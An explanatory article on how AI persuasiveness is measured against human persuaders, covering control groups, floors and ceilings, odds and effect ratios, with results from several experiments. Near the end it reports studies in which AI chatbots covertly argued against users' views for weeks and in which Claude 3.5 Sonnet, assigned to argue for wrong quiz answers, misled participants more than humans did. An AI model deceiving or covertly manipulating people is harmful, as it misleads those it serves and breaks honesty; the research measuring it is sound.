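# Measuring how persuasive AI is compared with humans: effect sizes on bounded scales and the use of ratios

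## How a change of mind becomes a number

Persuasion experiments measure how much an argument or a conversation changes people's views. Researchers ran them for decades with human speakers and writers, and more recently with AI, usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some experiments now put humans and AI in the same role to compare how much each changes people's views. The human or AI trying to change a view is the persuader, and the person whose view researchers measure is the persuadee.

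The result of such a comparison depends heavily on the scale. Nearly every outcome in this research, such as a rating from 0 to 100 or the share of people who support a policy, has a lowest possible value (the floor) and a highest (the ceiling), which limit how far persuasion can move it. A claim such as "three times as persuasive" therefore depends on where people started, as well as on the comparison group and the unit of measurement.

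### Asking twice, with a control group

The simplest measure is a person's support for a claim after reading an argument minus their support before. Anthropic (2024) used this measure in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. People rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words written by a person or by one of Anthropic's models, and then rated their support again. By this measure, Claude 3 Opus, the company's best model at the time, did not differ significantly from the human writers.

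Answers can change without any persuasion. Many people repeat their first answer, but others give a different one for no particular reason. Someone who happened to answer unusually low the first time will tend to answer higher the second, and some participants change their answers because they think the researchers want them to. Anthropic checked for this with arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and found almost no change. This is only somewhat reassuring, because people are certain about facts like these. Someone unsure whether governments should regulate AI companions might well answer differently the second time, even without reading an argument.

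In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had each persuadee rate a UK policy from 0 to 100. Their software then randomly assigned the persuadee to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control group that chatted about something non-political, and afterwards the persuadee rated the policy again. Because assignment was random, the groups differed at the outset only by chance, so the control group's average second rating is a good estimate of what the other groups would have averaged without persuasion. A persuader's effect is the average second rating in that persuader's group minus the control group's average second rating.

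Suppose everyone starts at 50. The control group drifts up to 52, people who talked with a human reach 56, and people who talked with an AI reach 61. The before-and-after change is 6 points for the human and 11 for the AI. Subtracting the control group's 2-point drift leaves 4 and 9. The AI leads by 5 points either way, because the drift is the same in both groups, but the ratio of the AI's effect to the human's rises from about 1.8 (11/6) to 2.25 (9/4).

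### What the first answer is for

That definition of the effect does not use the first rating. Random assignment already makes the comparison of second ratings fair, and many survey experiments skip the first question. Researchers ask it because adjusting for the answer makes the estimate more precise. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues adjusted for first ratings for this reason in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which reports an earlier set of experiments on AI persuaders alone.

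People disagree with each other far more than a single conversation changes any of them, and that disagreement is noise when the aim is to detect a shift of a few points. Much of it is predictable, though, because people who rated a policy at 80 before will mostly rate it high afterwards. The adjustment removes the predictable part:

adjusted effect = (difference in second ratings) − *b* × (difference in first ratings)

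Here *b* is how many points higher the second rating tends to be for each extra point on the first. If the AI's group happened to start 2 points above the control group and *b* is 0.8, then 1.6 points of the final gap come from that chance difference, and the formula subtracts them.

The gain from adjustment depends on *r*, the correlation between first and second answers. Adjustment multiplies the standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies by chance, by roughly √(1 − *r*²). With 1,000 persuadees in each of two groups and a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 25 points in their ratings, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 1.1 points without adjustment. If *r* is 0.8, adjustment reduces it to about 0.67, a cut of 40%. Achieving the same cut without adjustment would take nearly three times as many people.

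Results from real surveys are close to this. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated six classic political science experiments on 13,163 US adults and randomized whether people also answered the outcome question beforehand. In the three experiments that had separate treatment and control groups, as persuasion experiments do, asking the question beforehand cut the standard error by 31 to 48% at equal sample size.

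But effects were also about 20% smaller on average when people had answered beforehand. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found no such general pattern across six studies, but the later study was nearly ten times larger and found the shrinkage in almost every comparison. A plausible cause is that people who have just written down 40 feel some pressure not to write 60 a few minutes later. Jordan and colleagues found more shrinkage among people who correctly reported whether their answer had changed, which fits this explanation, though they treat the evidence as only suggestive. They still recommend asking twice in most cases, because a precise estimate that is slightly too low is usually closer to the truth than a noisy one.

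If asking for people's opinions beforehand shrinks every effect by a fifth, an AI effect of 15 points becomes 12 and a human effect of 10 becomes 8. The AI's lead drops from 5 points to 4, while the ratio stays at 1.5. This requires both effects to shrink by the same fraction, and these experiments, which tested things like party cues and question wording, provide no evidence on whether they do.

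### Rating points and shares of people

Outcomes come in two main types. One is a rating, such as agreement from 0 to 100. In both sets of experiments by Hackenburg's teams, the rating is the average of three answers. The earlier set asked whether the persuadee supports the policy, whether it would be a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. The "bad idea" answer is subtracted from 100 before averaging, so someone who answers 60, 30 and 65 scores (60 + 70 + 65) / 3 = 65. The other type is a yes or no, which researchers turn into the percentage of people who support the policy, sign the petition or give money.

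Both types run from 0 to 100, and researchers report changes in both as "percentage points" (pp), which is easy to misread. An effect of 10 percentage points on a rating scale means that the average answer rose by 10 out of 100, not that one person in ten changed sides. In a preprint of the *Levers* paper, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) described the answers as given on a "percentage point scale"; the accepted version uses the clearer "0-100 scale".

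A rating becomes a share when researchers pick a line, usually the midpoint, and count the people above it. Take five persuadees who each move up by exactly 5 points:

| Persuadee | Before | After | Above 50 before? | Above 50 after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 45 | no | no |
| 2 | 45 | 50 | no | no |
| 3 | 48 | 53 | no | yes |
| 4 | 60 | 65 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 70 | 75 | yes | yes |
| All five | average 52.6 | average 57.6 | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 |

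The average rises by 5 points, while the share above 50 rises by 20 percentage points, from 40% to 60%. The whole increase in the share comes from persuadee 3, who started just below 50. With a cutoff of 55, the share would not change, because nobody crosses it. When everyone moves up by the same amount, the change in the share is the fraction of people who started within that distance below the cutoff. A small change in ratings can therefore change the share above 50 much more when many people start near 50 than when the public is polarised.

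An average shift doesn't show how many people moved. The average is 5 points if five people each move 5 points, and also if one of them moves 25 and the other four don't move. In Anthropic's data, most people either didn't move or moved up one step on the seven-point scale. One step is a sixth of the range, or about 17 points out of 100, so an average shift equivalent to 5 points could mean that three people in ten moved up one step and the rest didn't move.

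Hackenburg and colleagues report their 2026 results both in rating points and as the share of opponents who changed sides. On the rating scale, AI led the groups of human persuaders by roughly 4 to 8 points. Among persuadees who began by opposing the policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, against 24 to 34% after talking with a human, a lead of 16.5 percentage points. The change of unit explains only part of the difference between the two leads. The second figure also excludes everyone who began neutral or in favour, and AI's lead in rating points was larger among sceptics, at 8.7 points for a persuadee at the 25th percentile of initial agreement, against 3.7 at the 75th.

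An effect measured as a share of people is not always larger than one measured as an average. In the same team's donation experiment, persuadees could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, and the main outcome was the percentage they gave. AI beat professional canvassers by 14.7 percentage points, or an average of 14.7 pence per person. The share of people who gave anything was only 6.0 points higher with AI. Much of AI's advantage came from larger gifts, which a yes-or-no count does not measure.

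Which form is better depends on the purpose. An election counts votes, so a campaign has good reason to care about who switches sides. For comparing two persuaders, the rating is usually more sensitive because it reflects every persuadee's movement, including that of someone who goes from 10 to 45 and remains an opponent.

### Starting level, room and uncertainty

The starting level is where people stand before persuasion, or where the control group stands. Room is the distance from there to the end of the scale in the direction of persuasion. The five persuadees above start at an average of 52.6, so someone arguing for the policy has 47.4 points of room and someone arguing against it has 52.6. At a starting level of 90, a persuader arguing in favour has only 10 points of room, so an effect of 15 is impossible. For the first ten issues in the *Levers* experiments, the researchers chose policies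 with moderate public support to keep starting levels away from both ends of the scale.

Every estimate is also uncertain because chance affects who takes part and which group they land in. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. In the first *Levers* experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o raised agreement by 8.43 points, with a standard error of 0.26, so the interval runs from about 7.9 to 8.9. If they repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. The interval accounts only for chance, so a poorly chosen control group, or the shrinkage from asking twice, could put the estimate off by more than the interval's width.

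### Odds and log-odds

Shares are also commonly expressed as odds or log-odds. The odds of an outcome are *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of people who show it, written as a fraction. If 80% support a policy, the odds of support are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, or four supporters for every non-supporter. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A log-odds value *x* converts back to a share with *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

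| Share | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.39 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.94 |

Log-odds have no floor or ceiling. They are zero at an even split, and have the same size but opposite signs at 20% and 80%. A change of one percentage point is a larger change in log-odds when the share is closer to 0% or 100%. Going from 50% to 80% adds 30 points and 1.39 in log-odds, while going from 80% to 95% adds only 15 points but 1.56 in log-odds. Whether the second change takes more persuasion is an empirical question that the formula does not settle. Calculating odds also requires knowing how many people are on each side, and an average rating of 80 does not imply four supporters for every opponent.

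### One result, three multiples

Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers in their donation experiment. A made-up experiment illustrates what can go into a multiple like that. Support for a policy is 40% in the control group, 50% among people who talked with a human persuader, and 60% among people who talked with an AI.

Dividing the two shares gives a level ratio of 60 / 50 = 1.2, which doesn't use the control group. Dividing the odds instead gives an odds ratio of 1.5, because the odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 after the AI and 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 after the human. Subtracting the control group's 40% from each share first leaves an effect of 20 points for the AI and 10 for the human, so the effect ratio is 2.

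The AI can therefore be described as 1.2, 1.5 or 2 times as persuasive as the human, and all three ratios are correctly calculated from the same three percentages. A reader who sees only one of these ratios cannot tell how it was calculated.

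## The control group and the human persuaders behind a comparison

The ratio of the AI's effect to the human effect depends partly on what researchers have the control group do, which sets the zero point for both effects, and on which people the AI is compared with. These choices can double the ratio even when the AI is the same, and published experiments differ widely on both.

### What the control group does

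A common control is a chat about something harmless, as in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. *DeliberationBench* (2026) tested whether chatbots change opinions in the way organised public deliberation does, and its control group talked with a chatbot about travel. Six of the experiment's twelve topics concerned how people interact with chatbots, and merely using a chatbot might change someone's mind about those. Because the control group used one too, the comparison excludes that effect.

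Other control groups have no conversation at all. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) showed the control group an unrelated video. In an experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), some participants saw a blank page instead of a campaign advertisement because of a technical fault, and the researchers moved them into the control group. This probably makes little difference for a topic like the minimum wage, since neither a blank page nor an unrelated video gives anyone a reason to reconsider their view.

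One-sided reading material gives a control group a reason to change its views. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave their control group information cards that favoured one side, so their baseline already includes some persuasion. The amount can be large. In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 raised agreement by 10.5 points, 3.6 points more than a 200-word message by the same model. The message therefore raised agreement by about 6.9 points. If the control group had read it, the measured effect of the same conversation would have been 3.6 points.

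Giving the control group a persuasive message to read doesn't change the AI's lead over humans in points, but it can distort the ratio of their effects. Suppose that, compared with an unrelated chat, an AI has an effect of 13 points and a human an effect of 8. The lead is 5 points and the ratio is about 1.6. If the control group instead reads a message that moves it by 7 points, the effects become 6 and 1, and the ratio becomes 6. A less persuasive human, with an effect of 5 points against the unrelated chat, would now have an effect of −2, and the ratio would be meaningless. Reading material is a reasonable control for measuring what a conversation adds to a leaflet, but a poor one for measuring how many times as persuasive as humans AI is.

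### Who stands for "human"

In Anthropic's 2024 test, three study participants wrote arguments for each of 56 claims, and Anthropic promised a bonus to the most persuasive writer. The company acknowledged that the writers were not experts in persuasion. Their arguments scored highest, though not significantly higher than those of Claude 3 Opus.

That result is weaker evidence of equality than it may sound. A non-significant difference doesn't rule out a real one in either direction, and only three people rated each argument. Anthropic also averaged the model's score over four different prompts, so a campaign that picked the best prompt might have done better than that average. Chen and colleagues also noted in a 2025 paper that people who read the human arguments were much more likely to be repeat participants, and that Anthropic compared persuaders across all claims together instead of within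 each claim. The test still suggests that by early 2024 a good model could write short arguments about as well as untrained people with a modest incentive.

Chen and colleagues compared AI with stronger human persuaders. Their first experiment used a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he wanted undocumented immigrants to be eligible for in-state college tuition. They chose it because it had worked well in earlier research. A chatbot running Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for immigrants' access to education and benefits by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the video raised it by 0.35. Their second experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements, 30 to 60 seconds long, on three issues. The advertisements did 0.06 points better on the five-point scale and equally well when measured by the share of people who agreed.

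By 2026 the result had changed, at least against advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le tested four newer models, which on average raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a human advocate's short video, an effect ratio of 1.5. The blank-page fault had left them without a human result on the minimum wage, so they used one from the 2025 experiment, where an advertisement had moved opinion by 9.7 points. They reweighted the 2025 participants to resemble the new ones, which lowered the estimate to 5.9. The models' effect was 13.6 points, so the ratio is 2.3 with the reweighted figure and 1.4 with the original. Reweighting is defensible because the two samples differed, but the differences were small, and it is uncomfortable that so much of the ratio depends on it.

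### Five groups of human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues gave five groups of humans the same task, so we can see how much the choice of group matters. Their three attitude experiments covered ten UK policy stances, including keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age and banning social media for under-16s. Each stance included its main drawback, such as the monarchy's cost to taxpayers.

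The persuadees came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Human persuaders logged in during fixed four-hour windows, and the researchers randomly assigned each persuadee on arrival, so humans and AI worked on the same days with the same kind of people. The two sides took turns typing for two to ten turns, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI side used models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which the researchers prompted to lead with facts and evidence because that strategy had worked best in the *Levers* experiments.

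Nobody told persuadees whether their partner was human. This could inflate the AI's measured effect if people discount arguments they know come from a machine, but the available evidence suggests they don't. In a 2025 experiment, Chen and colleagues had one chatbot introduce itself as a human and another as an AI, and the two had the same effect.

Live matching also causes problems. Persuadees assigned to a human waited longer and sometimes found none free, though the researchers report that neither problem changed the AI's lead. Between 4 and 5% of matched persuadees left without giving a final rating, and in two of the three experiments fewer left the AI group than the human groups. If those who stayed with the AI were easier to persuade, its measured lead would be too large. The AI still led when the researchers applied Lee bounds, a method that discards the most favourable results from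 the group with fewer dropouts until the dropout rates match.

They estimated the effects with a regression, which has this form:

second rating = *b* × first rating + issue + group + *c* × earlier conversations + persuader + persuadee + chance

The group term is the effect relative to the control group, which is set to zero. The first rating plays the same role as in the adjustment formula above. The issue term allows for some policies being more popular than others, and *c* allows for people responding differently after they have taken part in a few conversations. The persuader term mainly affects the uncertainty of the estimate. The 19 professional canvassers held 975 conversations, about 50 each, so one unusually persuasive canvasser would raise the effect in about 50 conversations. Treating the 975 as unrelated would make the estimate look more precise than it is. The persuadee term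 makes the same correction for people who took part more than once.

The humans differed a great deal in skill, preparation and pay:

- Random laypeople were 132 Prolific workers on £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth.
- Selected laypeople were 87 of the best performers from a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants.
- The professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and saw the issues a week in advance.
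- The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten issues by vote, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research.
- The coached debaters were 43 of the same people after another eight hours with a training tool. It let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the persuadee, and read what the AI would have written in their place.

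All groups except the random laypeople also competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Human effect (95% interval) | AI's lead (95% interval) | AI effect (sum) | Effect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) | 12.9 | 2.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) | 12.8 | 1.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) | 12.8 | 1.8 |
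| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) | 12.9 | 1.6 |
| Coached debaters | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) | 13.8 | 1.4 |

The AI's effect is around 13 points in every row, but the ratio falls by half, almost entirely because the human persuaders get better. "AI is 2.7 times as persuasive as humans" and "AI is 1.4 times as persuasive as humans" each summarize a row fairly, but neither means much without specifying which humans. The relevant ratio is 1.9 for a charity deciding whether to replace its canvassers, and 1.4 for judging whether AI has passed the best human persuaders, though that figure covers only the best the researchers could recruit.

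Surprisingly, the canvassers did no better than laypeople selected through a tournament, despite having by far the highest hourly pay and the most experience. One likely reason is that the tournament selected people for exactly this task, typing to strangers on Prolific, whereas canvassers' experience comes largely from speaking to people.

Coaching helped less than the last two rows suggest. When the researchers compared the debaters before and after coaching in a single model, the gain was 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so coaching may have had no effect. In that model, the AI's lead over the uncoached debaters was 6.0 points rather than 4.6, which would raise the ratio in that row from 1.6 to about 1.7. The AI was ahead on all ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points, so its lead does not depend on one or two favourable topics.

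The researchers also used a ratio to set bonuses for selected laypeople and both groups of debaters. For each conversation, they paid £15 multiplied by the persuader's effectiveness relative to AI, so someone half as effective as the AI would earn £7.50. The average bonuses were about £8 for selected laypeople, £8.50 for debaters and £10 for coached debaters, or 53%, 57% and 67% of £15. Dividing the human effects in the table by the AI effects gives similar figures of 56%, 64% and 70%.

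With the AI's effect at about 13 points, the bonus made each extra point of persuasion worth roughly £1.15, whatever the persuader's current level. The random laypeople and the canvassers had no bonus, so the differences between the rows reflect money as well as skill. Repeating the experiment with a bonus for the canvassers might show how persuasive they are at their best.

### The AI at human length and speed

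All of these figures are effects per conversation, and the debaters and the AI contributed very different amounts of text to each conversation. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly.

In the experiment with the coached debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a version of the AI limited to human length and speed. Its replies came after a delay averaging 92 seconds and were supposed to average 51 words. Delays are easy to program, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. Some kept writing too much and others too little. So the researchers reset each model's target every day, using

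new target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

where *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of the planned conversations already finished. If a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations and *E* is 51, the new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. Later messages make up for earlier ones, and the overall average ends close to the debaters'.

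The limited AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI without limits beat the limited version by 4.2 points, essentially its whole lead over the debaters. The researchers therefore attribute the AI's advantage to how much information it can deliver. The limit cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Persuadees also rated the limited AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. These ratings fell by nearly twice as much as those for feeling understood or enjoying the conversation.

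The tie is good evidence that length and speed together explain the lead. It is weaker evidence about which of them matters, because the researchers restricted both at once, and it does not establish that factual claims cause the persuasion. Coaching raised the debaters' number of factual claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they finished at between four and five. The limited AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. Across all the groups, effects rise closely with the number of claims, but the groups differ in many other ways, and nobody randomly assigned the number of claims by itself.

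The choice of unit can reverse the ranking. Per conversation, the AI was 1.4 times as persuasive as the coached debaters. But the debaters' messages averaged about 61 words after coaching, and the AI's were nearly five times as long. If both sides sent the same number of messages, the debaters were more than three times as persuasive per word.

The AI probably still persuades more per minute than the human debaters. An adult reading at around 240 words a minute needs a little over a minute to read one of the AI's messages. With a debater, the persuadee waits a minute and a half and then reads for 15 seconds, so each exchange with the AI takes somewhat less time. In the 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues, however, a human video advertisement persuaded people at a faster rate than the chatbots did. The video lasted a minute at most and had an effect of 13.5 points. The chatbots had an effect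 of 20.3 points, but they typically wrote 614 words, which take about two and a half minutes to read, not counting the time participants spent typing.

Whether to use the effect per conversation or per minute depends on how much time people will give. An organisation deploying a chatbot has no reason to slow it down or shorten its replies, so the effect per conversation is the more relevant figure. The effect per minute matters more when people will give only a moment of attention, as with most advertising. The comparison with the limited AI tested a narrower question, whether the AI argues better than a top debater when neither can say more than the other, and found that it did not.

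### Text, strangers and paid participants

Text-only conversations may disadvantage humans more than AI. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a limitation of their experiments and say that humans might do better by voice, on video or in person, where rapport and empathy may matter more. But they also cite research finding that political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and that skilled, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

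Neither finding fully rules out the possibility that typing held the human debaters back. They produced 54 words in 95 seconds, about 34 words a minute, which is close to ordinary typing speed. People speak at around 150 words a minute. If the amount of information explains the AI's lead, speaking would give debaters much more than a warmer tone of voice, because they could convey more information in the same time. An AI that had to speak would also lose some of its advantage, because it could not deliver 294 words instantly. The gap might well be smaller in speech, but that would have to be tested.

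The chat software also put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. It blocked copying and pasting, to keep anyone from submitting AI-written text, and did not let persuaders type while waiting for a reply. The researchers accept that this may have slowed the humans compared with settings where people can paste in prepared answers. A professional who answers the same objections every day would normally have such answers ready.

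All the human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, such as a doctor writing to a patient. They offer no evidence that it does, and the table above includes no comparison with a friend or family doctor.

Finally, the persuadees were paid to take part, and the researchers note that it is hard to get 14 minutes of sustained discussion from unpaid people. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much this can matter. They recruited 3,160 people to use a custom-built chatbot in everyday life. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income for eight weeks, but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.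 Another group used an ordinary version and then, in a survey at the end, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

The single conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, while the eight weeks of covert persuasion moved them by 0.034, about a tenth as much. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were 21 percentage points and 1 percentage point, respectively. The covert effect was smaller partly because 40% of that group never had a conversation in which basic income came up, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. But even if the entire effect came from the other 60%, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations among them, so a passing mention must also persuade far less than a full discussion.

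These participants were also paid, so an unpaid public might be even harder to reach. The experiment had no human persuaders, but a canvasser who could discuss a topic only when it came up would presumably lose most of their effect too. No one has tested whether AI's lead over humans would shrink in proportion or disappear.

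## What the floor and ceiling do to an effect

Even with the same persuaders and control group, the size of an effect can depend on the persuadees' initial ratings. One reason is that a rating cannot go past the end of its scale. The other reason rests on an assumption that equally strong persuasion changes ratings less near the ends.

### Running out of scale

Suppose five persuadees start at 50, 70, 85, 95 and 100 on a scale that stops at 100, and that without this ceiling an AI would raise each of them by 15 points and a human would raise each by 5. With the ceiling, the AI raises them by 15, 15, 15, 5 and 0, an average of 10. The human raises them by 5, 5, 5, 5 and 0, an average of 4. The AI's lead drops from 10 points to 6 and the effect ratio from 3 to 2.5, because a larger effect reaches the ceiling from a lower starting point.

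This problem is hard to see in the group's average. These five people start at an average of 80, which is 20 points below the ceiling, but two of them are too close to 100 for a push of 15 to have its full effect. The size of the problem depends on how many people start near the end of the scale, and ratings often cluster there. A persuadee who answers 100 before and after a conversation may have become much surer, but the data will show no change. Averaging three answers doesn't fully solve the problem. Someone who answers 100, 80 and 75 has an average of 85, but their first answer can't go any higher.

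The measured effect in the example is still correct, because the average rating did rise by 10 points under the AI. But those 10 points are not a measure of how strong the AI's push was.

### Equal pushes, unequal steps

Effects can also shrink before anyone reaches the end of the scale. Suppose each person's underlying support for a policy can be any number, and they say yes if it is above a cutoff. If a persuader raises everyone's underlying support by the same amount, only people just below the cutoff change their answer. There are probably many such people if half the public already supports the policy, but few if 95% do.

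The usual way to model this is the curve that converts log-odds into shares, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), with *x* standing for the underlying scale. The slope of the curve gives the change in the share for a small push:

slope = e^(−*x*) / (1 + e^(−*x*))² = *p* × (1 − *p*)

The last step works because 1 − *p* equals e^(−*x*) / (1 + e^(−*x*)). The slope is 0.25 at an even split and 0.0475 at 5% or 95%, so a small push moves the share about five times as far in the middle as it does near the ends. A larger push passes through several slopes on its way. This is what happens when a persuader adds 1 to the log-odds:

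| Starting share | Slope | Share after the push | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 12.5% | +7.5 pp |
| 20% | 0.16 | 40.5% | +20.5 pp |
| 50% | 0.25 | 73.1% | +23.1 pp |
| 80% | 0.16 | 91.6% | +11.6 pp |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 98.1% | +3.1 pp |

The curve is equally steep at 20% and 80% support, but the same upward push produces nearly twice as large a change from 20%, because it moves support toward the steep middle of the curve. A persuader arguing for a popular policy will therefore look weaker than an equally skilled one arguing for an unpopular policy, unless the unpopular policy has almost no support.

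The logistic curve changes the AI's lead over a human, in percentage points, more than it changes the ratio of their effects. If an AI adds 1 to the log-odds and a human adds 0.5, the AI leads by 10.9 points when starting from 50% but by only 1.2 points when starting from 95%. The ratio of the AI's effect to the human's falls from 1.9 to 1.6.

Real persuasion may not follow this curve. The last 5% of holdouts might be much more stubborn than the curve implies, or they might never have heard the argument.

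### Is AI especially good with sceptics?

Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that AI's lead dropped from 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of starting agreement to 3.7 at the 75th. They caution that this may partly be because people who already agreed had less room to move up the scale, so the drop may not mean that AI is especially good at persuading sceptics.

*Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on social networks, names these two readings. A "mechanical" interaction comes only from the shape of the curve, and a "conceptual" one is a real difference in people's underlying preferences.

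The main text of the 2026 paper doesn't give the ratings at those two percentiles, but data from a similar experiment allow a plausible guess, and so a rough test. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also averaged three answers on 0 to 100 scales, and its participants started at an average of 50 with a standard deviation of about 26. If the ratings followed a bell curve with that average and spread, the two percentiles would be near 33 and 67.

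Someone who starts at 67 has 33 points of room, and AI's average effect is about 13 points, so few people there would hit the ceiling. The remaining explanation is that the same push moves a rating less near the ends of the scale, as on a logistic curve. On that curve, if a human push raises a rating of 50 by 7 points and an AI push raises it by 13, the same pushes would give AI a lead of 6.1 points from a start of 33 and 4.6 points from 67. The lead would therefore shrink by about a quarter, but the actual lead shrank by 57%.

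Other assumptions support the "less room" reading better. If each persuader closes a fixed fraction of the distance to 100, that distance halves between 33 and 67, so a lead of 8.7 would become 4.3, close to the 3.7 the researchers found. If the two percentiles were really at 45 and 85, the curve alone would cut the lead by more than 60%.

Results from the bottom of the scale would help decide between these models. If persuaders close a fixed fraction of the distance to the top of the scale, AI's lead should be largest among the most committed opponents. The curve predicts a smaller lead among them, about 3 points from a starting rating of 10 compared with about 6 from a rating of 40. Estimates at two percentiles from a linear model can't settle this, because a linear model fits a straight line whatever the true shape is.

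Some evidence suggests that AI's lead really does depend on whom it is persuading. The lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The ceiling doesn't obviously explain this gap, because knowledge is not a position on the rating scale. The gap also fits the researchers' view that AI wins by supplying more information, which should matter most to people who have little. But at 1.6 points, it is too small to account for a drop from 8.7 to 3.7.

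AI converted 48% of the people who initially opposed the policy, against 24 to 34% for humans. The ceiling is not a serious explanation for this gap, because everyone who opposed the policy had at least half the scale ahead of them. But supporters had no side left to change to, so conversion rates can't be used to test whether AI is better with sceptics than with supporters. Less room on the scale probably explains a good part of the contrast between the percentiles, and it remains unproven that AI is especially good at persuading sceptics.

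### A quiz with unequal room

A cleaner test would have the same persuaders push people in both directions, with much more room to move them in one direction than the other. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) comes close. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. Some worked alone. Others discussed each question in a chat with a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and for each question the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive humans could earn a £10 bonus.

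People working alone got 70.2% of the answers right. A truthful persuader could therefore raise accuracy by at most about 30 points, while a deceptive one could lower it by up to about 70.

The main outcome was compliance, the percentage of answers that matched what the persuader argued for. A follow-up compared the model DeepSeek v3 with the humans from the first experiment on the question types included in both experiments.

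| AI model | Arguing for | Human compliance | AI compliance | AI's lead | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | right answer | 85.1% | 88.6% | 3.5 pp | 1.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | wrong answer | 35.4% | 45.7% | 10.3 pp | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek v3 | right answer | 89.8% | 91.9% | 2.1 pp | 1.29 |
| DeepSeek v3 | wrong answer | 28.2% | 34.7% | 6.5 pp | 1.35 |

Claude's lead over humans was three times as large in points when it argued for the wrong answer as when it argued for the right one, but the two leads are much closer in odds.

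The ceiling could explain most of the contrast. The humans' odds of compliance with the truth were 85.1 / 14.9 = 5.7. If Claude had the same advantage in odds when telling the truth as when lying, a ratio of 1.54, its odds would be 8.8, which is a compliance rate of 89.8% and a lead of 4.7 points. So the ceiling alone would shrink the lead from 10.3 points to 4.7, more than four-fifths of the way to the actual 3.5. The remaining 1.2 points are less than one standard error of Claude's lead when telling the truth.

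Accuracy shows the same pattern. Claude raised it by 12.2 points when truthful and lowered it by 15.1 when deceptive, but in log-odds the effects are 0.69 and 0.65. The humans moved accuracy by 7.8 points in either direction. The odds ratios comparing Claude with the humans are nearly equal, at 1.32 for truth and 1.35 for deception.

These calculations are weakened by using averages over easy and hard questions, because odds computed from an average differ from the average of each question's odds. In a 2026 revision, Schoenegger and colleagues fitted a model to the individual answers, leaving out 12 questions that over 90% of solo quiz takers had got right. Claude's odds ratio was 1.54 for truth and 1.64 for deception, and there was no sign that it depended on how hard the question was.

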